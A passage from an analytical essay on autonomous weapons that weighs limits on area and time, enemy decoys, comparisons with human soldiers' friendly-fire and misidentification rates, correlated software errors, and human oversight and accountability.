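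Limiting how long a weapon operates does not protect against decoys prepared in advance. A plywood tank that has stood in a field for a month will deceive a weapon that operates for ten seconds as easily as one that operates for 24 hours. But if the weapon is confined to a square mile, the enemy can only trick it into striking something within that area. If no civilians are there, the attacker only wastes a munition. If the area contains an occupied farmhouse, a strike on a decoy beside the house may kill the family, however short the mission is.

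Limits on area and time therefore protect civilians from enemy deception only if someone has established that the area is empty, and only while nobody can bring civilians into it. If the enemy sends in a bus, a supervising operator who sees it can stop the attack. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the enemy may jam the link that supervision depends on. They argue that the weapon then needs tighter restrictions on its targets and a fail-safe mechanism.

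### Whether tight limits leave a use for autonomy

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons can find targets whose positions nobody knows. Limiting a weapon to one square mile and 15 minutes takes away most of this ability. If ten tanks are scattered at random over 100 square miles, a munition confined to one square mile has about one chance in ten of finding a tank. The army would need about ten munitions to hit each tank, even if the munitions never missed.

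Limiting a weapon to a small area is harder when the target is moving. A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour from the centre of a circle with an area of one square mile leaves it in less than two minutes. If the tank was last seen half an hour ago, it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 270 square miles. A commander whose information is recent enough to choose the right square mile may be able to aim an ordinary weapon at the tank instead. Commanders will therefore be under pressure to enlarge the area, and each enlargement will seem reasonable when a column has just escaped from the smaller one.

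Autonomy is still useful for some military purposes under tight limits. A drone may lose the link to its operator in the last two minutes before it reaches a tank that the operator has already seen. A ship's gun has to shoot down a missile faster than a person can aim. A gun crew may know that eight vehicles are in a field but not where each will be when the shell arrives, and armies have bought sensor-fused shells for this situation. In each case, autonomy covers a short interval at the end of an attack that people have largely planned.

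The limits can also be looser in some places than in others. Where only one civilian vessel enters each square mile of sea every 10,000 hours, a weapon could search 100 square miles for 15 minutes with a 0.25 per cent chance that a vessel enters the area, the same chance as in the short mission on land. Near a busy road, even one square mile may be far too much. A single figure in a treaty would be too strict for that stretch of sea and too lax near the road. Boulanin and colleagues likewise found that no single combination of controls suited every situation in their scenarios.

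Setting limits on area and duration according to civilian traffic preserves the military value of long searches mainly where there are few civilians. Over farmland, at the assumed rate of 0.01 vehicles per square mile per hour, a munition that searches 100 square miles can stay active for only 36 seconds before the chance of a civilian vehicle entering the area reaches 1 per cent. An army that wants to hunt tanks there for hours cannot choose an area and duration that give both a useful search and a low chance of meeting civilians.

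## Human combatants under deception as a standard of comparison

Autonomous weapons and soldiers will both sometimes strike the wrong target, however tight the weapons' limits are. Armies send 19-year-olds into towns very different from where they trained, and nobody demands proof that they will see through every enemy trick. Some defenders of autonomous weapons therefore object that critics hold machines to a standard that people have never met.

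### The argument from human error

The argument has three premises:

1. Opponents deceive soldiers, and soldiers make mistakes in conditions they did not train for.
2. The law of war lets soldiers fight anyway, as long as they act reasonably and in good faith.
3. A weapon that makes no more mistakes than soldiers would make in the same circumstances puts civilians in no more danger.

Therefore, a weapon has to do as well as soldiers, and does not have to be perfect.

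This would weaken the case against operating limits without refuting any of the sceptic's premises. Even if a limit did little to help a commander predict what the weapon would do, the weapon might be acceptable because a soldier in its place would do worse.

The best-known advocate is the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2015). He doubts that machines will ever behave perfectly in battle but expects them eventually to behave better than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, and it feels no fear or anger. It may also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

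Arkin would use such robots only alongside soldiers, in narrow missions such as guarding a perimeter, and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the human standard attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium in the meantime. His laboratory had tested only a prototype, in simulation. Because he would restrict the robots' use in these ways, his version of the argument depends on operating limits and cannot replace them.

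In the United Nations talks, the United States pointed out that commanders sometimes mistake civilians for combatants in good faith, and argued that automation could reduce such harm (*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, 2018). In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), it compared software with people explicitly. It considered it reasonable to rely on software that seldom mistakes civilian objects for targets, "even relative to" a person, if other intelligence agrees and combat leaves little time. But that passage is about software that advises a person, so it does not show that the United States would accept the same test for a weapon that selects its own targets.

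Advocates also differ on which human should be the standard. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets the standard above the average soldier's performance. That average includes soldiers who commit war crimes, and Arkin himself calls the bar unfortunately low. The law requires reasonable care, which the U.S. Department of Defense, in a 2017 submission to the talks, would judge by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. A weapon could outperform the average soldier and still be less careful than a competent officer would expect.

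### Friendly fire

Friendly fire is a useful measure of honest error because hardly any soldier wants to shoot a comrade. The figures vary widely, partly because people count different things. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report for the U.S. Congress, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths (24 per cent) and 72 of 467 non-fatal injuries (15 per cent) in the 1991 Gulf War. That is 17 per cent of deaths and injuries combined, but CBS News' *Friendly Fire Deaths At All-Time Low* gives 17 per cent as the share of deaths alone. Salon's *Is the Army lying about friendly fire deaths?* (2009) cites an Army report that gives the same 35 deaths as 12 per cent of a total of 298, which probably includes people who died outside combat.

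| Forces and period | Deaths from friendly fire | Deaths counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S., New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13 | 99 | 13% |
| U.S., Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 22 | 91 | 24% |
| U.S., Gulf War, 1991 | 35 | 148 | 24% |
| U.S. Army, Iraq, 2003 to early 2009 | 24 | 3,059 | 0.8% |
| U.S. Army, Afghanistan, to early 2009 | 6 | 484 | 1.2% |
| Israel, Gaza ground operation, to December 2023 | 13 | 105 | 12% |

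The two wartime surveys in the table count only cases in which someone fired deliberately, believing the target was an enemy. The Israeli figure, from Ynetnews' *One-fifth of troop fatalities in Gaza due to friendly fire or accidents*, likewise covers soldiers whom comrades mistook for the enemy. A month later, NPR's *Friendly fire and accidents have killed a lot of Israeli soldiers* (2024) put the share at nearly a fifth (36 of 188 deaths), but this included accidents such as armoured vehicles running over soldiers. In a later count from Israel National News, friendly fire caused 31 of 451 deaths, or 7 per cent.

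For years, military writers assumed that friendly fire caused about 2 per cent of casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* traces a figure of this size to a 1982 study in which Charles Shrader, an Army officer, examined 269 incidents. Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, compared the 2 per cent figure with medical surveys of casualties, called it nonsense and put the true rate five to ten times higher.

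The very low friendly-fire figures for Iraq and Afghanistan are doubtful. The Army credited better training and technology, but historians told Salon they did not believe the numbers. Officers also have reasons to hide such deaths. The Army told the family of Lieutenant Kenneth Ballard that enemy fire had killed him in May 2004, then admitted 16 months later that it was friendly fire. Concealment was harder in 1991 because only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which left traces on whatever they hit.

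These percentages are not error rates, because they also depend on how many soldiers the enemy killed. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans in 1991, the 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 per cent of the total instead of 24, even though American soldiers would have made the same number of mistakes.

An Army analysis covered 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which soldiers fired directly at friendly forces. Poor coordination was the main cause of 45 per cent of the incidents, and misidentification was the main cause of 26 per cent. A weapon with perfect recognition software would still need information about where its own side's units were, and the same information would help a soldier.

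### Decoys over Kosovo

When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces set out decoys for its pilots. One pilot recalls, in an account from NDU Press (2019), that the decoys multiplied as the campaign went on. How much the pilots really hit became a public dispute:

| | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate at the end of the war | 120 | 220 | 450 |
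| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Verifiably destroyed, according to Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Newsweek figures, repeated in Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*, came from what Newsweek called a suppressed Air Force report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* counters that it was a working draft from August 1999. The two sides also counted different things. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the 93 "tanks" included self-propelled guns, and damaged vehicles as well as destroyed ones. Investigators had found 26 wrecks, 14 of them tanks. For the rest, NATO relied on other evidence and argued that the Serbs could easily have removed damaged vehicles.

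NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, published by The Independent, gives some idea of how often decoys worked. Investigators confirmed 26 strikes on site and 67 from several sources, and found 19 duplicate reports and nine decoys. They could not confirm the other 60. Excluding the duplicates, at least nine of 162 strikes, or 6 per cent, hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes did too, the share was 43 per cent.

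The investigators also suspected that pilots had mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones. Critics writing to Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the investigators, who had found wrecked civilian vehicles at many places where pilots had reported destroying a tank or a carrier. These records show that an enemy can deceive trained pilots, but nobody recorded how many decoys the pilots recognised and left alone.

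### Mock battles and laboratory tests

The U.S. Army's National Training Center comes closer to measuring decisions. In its mock battles, guns fire laser pulses, and sensors on vehicles and soldiers register the hits. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an analysis of 83 battles between battalion-sized forces, in which friendly direct fire caused at least 1 per cent of the visiting units' vehicle losses. Artillery did worse, with about 3.6 per cent of its fire missions hitting friendly forces. Only a third of missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something hit the wrong side.

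The analysts examined 18 cases of direct fire on friendly vehicles. Better knowledge of where friendly units and stray vehicles were could have prevented 15 of them. The other three, in which friendly and enemy vehicles were close together, required a device to tell friend from enemy. These mock battles are safer and less frightening than real ones, and dust sometimes blocked the lasers, so the true rates in combat may be quite different.

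Psychologists who study police shootings use a simpler design. A volunteer sees a picture of a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and has to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" before a deadline. Cutting the deadline from 850 to 630 milliseconds produces more mistakes. Because the error rate depends heavily on the deadline, comparing it with the error rate of software that had no such deadline, or of a pilot who had ten seconds, would be misleading.

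### Holding the conditions equal

A fair comparison would give people and software the same task, information, time and exposure to deception. It would also measure their wrongful strikes when both hit the same share of real targets, since a weapon can avoid mistakes by hardly ever firing.

Equal information matters because much of the advantage Arkin expects from robots comes from distance rather than autonomy. Someone flying an armed drone from a bunker does not have to shoot first in self-defence either, and sees through the same camera the software would use. The United States made a similar point in 2018, when it listed remotely piloted aircraft among the technologies that reduce the need for immediate fire in self-defence. An autonomous drone should therefore have to perform better than a remote pilot, as well as better than a frightened infantryman.

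Testing people and software under equal deception is hard because different tricks may fool them. A person may easily spot a printed patch that makes software miss a lorry, but believe a false radio report that the software never receives. Testers could give two teams the same time and money, ask one to deceive people and the other to deceive the software, and compare the worst results for the people and for the software.

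None of the evidence above meets these conditions. The friendly-fire counts and the Kosovo totals don't show how a machine would have done in the same place, and the outdoor tests of recognition software against patches measured only the software. The sceptic's second and third premises would also apply to a comparison under realistic deception. Testers would have to find out how many mistakes the weapon makes when an enemy is trying to deceive it, even if it only had to make fewer than soldiers do. A weapon with the same error rate as soldiers would still be more dangerous if it were so cheap that an army carried out ten times as many strikes.

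Commanders also need to know when mistakes are likely. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users need to predict when a weapon will work more than they need to explain why. He compares advanced systems with animals in combat roles. A handler cannot say exactly what a search dog smells, but can learn when to trust it. On this view, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers may still be the worse choice if its commander does not expect the mistakes it does make.

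### One hundred decision-makers

The main objection to premise 3 is that weapons with the same software share the same weaknesses, whereas people's weaknesses vary. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces at once because of hacking, enemy manipulation or a simple software error.

Suppose 100 decision-makers each make one decision per round and err 2 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they make two mistakes per round on average, and ten or more in only about one round in 29,000. If they all share the same errors, they still average two mistakes per round, but they make none in 49 rounds out of 50 and 100 in the other.

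Real groups fall somewhere in between. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical round departs from the average, shows how quickly the risk changes:

| Correlation between errors | Average mistakes per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 2 | 14 |

The rare bad round can do more than 50 times the harm of an ordinary one. Two wrongful strikes on a neutral country's ships may lead to an apology, while 100 in one night may start a war. The average is also the same only if the bad round happens by chance, not if an enemy can cause it at will.

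Defenders can reply that soldiers' errors are not independent either. Soldiers share training, doctrine and intelligence, and one outdated record can mislead everyone who relies on it. In January 1945 an American division began shelling ahead of its attack on the town of Osheim. German tanks had waited for the barrage to begin before firing on the leading American battalion. The battalion thought its own artillery was hitting it, and the Americans stopped the barrage. The division later adopted a rule that gunners should finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the rule may have contributed to later friendly-fire incidents, in which every battery following it would have made the same mistake.

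This reply is right that the difference is one of degree, and the table shows that even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the spread. But soldiers under one doctrine still see the battlefield from different places and have different experience, and some disobey, while copies of one program normally give the same output when they receive the same input.

A second reply is that an army can correct its machines all at once. The United States noted in 2019 that software updates could improve a weapon's ability to avoid civilian casualties. An update can remove a fault from every weapon of a type, whereas an army has to teach soldiers one class at a time and then teach their replacements. This is an advantage over a long war, but it does not help the first time the weapons are deceived, and an update can give every weapon a new fault that nobody has found yet.

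Armies could also make their weapons less alike. Suppose 100 weapons ran four different programs, 25 on each, and each program failed in 2 per cent of rounds, independently of the others. At least one group of 25 would fail in about one round in 13, but all 100 would fail together in only about one round in six million. The army would have to pay for four sets of tests, and the programs might fail together more often if their developers had trained them on the same pictures.

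### Noticing mistakes and answering for them

People sometimes notice that something is odd even when their other information suggests nothing is wrong. During the Gulf War, an American tank unit heard by radio that all of a second unit's vehicles were behind it. The first unit destroyed two Iraqi tanks that crossed in front of it, and minutes later saw two more vehicles heading the same way. These were the second unit's scouts, and one gunner called out to hold fire because he noticed on the thermal imager that they had the "hot wheels" of American infantry fighting vehicles.

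Software could learn to recognise hot wheels, but only if engineers had thought to include them. Scharre calls machines brittle because they may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside their programming, where a person might use common sense. But people do not reliably notice clues like the hot wheels. In another Gulf War incident, American tank crews saw Iraqi grenades exploding against American fighting vehicles, mistook the explosions for enemy gun flashes, and fired on their own side.

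Scharre compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that need a person's approval for each strike, whereas Arkin compares them with unaided soldiers. The person is a fail-safe against a fault that could otherwise keep a weapon attacking until it ran out of ammunition. If the operators in the 100-weapon example each caught half of the mistakes, they would reduce the average from two mistakes to one and the worst round from 100 to about 50. They could prevent more if the first operator to notice a mistake warned the others.

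That benefit depends on operators having the time and will to check. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how Israeli operators in Gaza often spent only about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system proposed and frequently just approved its recommendations.

Soldiers, unlike munitions, can also be held accountable for what they did. A court can try a soldier who fires recklessly, and comrades and commanders can demand an explanation. The U.S. Department of Defense maintained in 2017 that responsibility stays with people, including those who do wrong in developing or testing a weapon. It also maintained that mere accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if civilians die. If a commander launched a weapon in good faith and its engineers tested it properly, a wrongful strike may be nobody's fault.

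An honest mistake by a soldier may be nobody's fault either, and armies often fail to hold people to account, as the concealed friendly-fire deaths show. Machines might improve accountability. The United States has suggested that weapons could automatically log how they operate, and Arkin has suggested that robots working beside soldiers could report violations by robots or soldiers. But a log would have helped Lieutenant Ballard's family only if the Army had been willing to release it.
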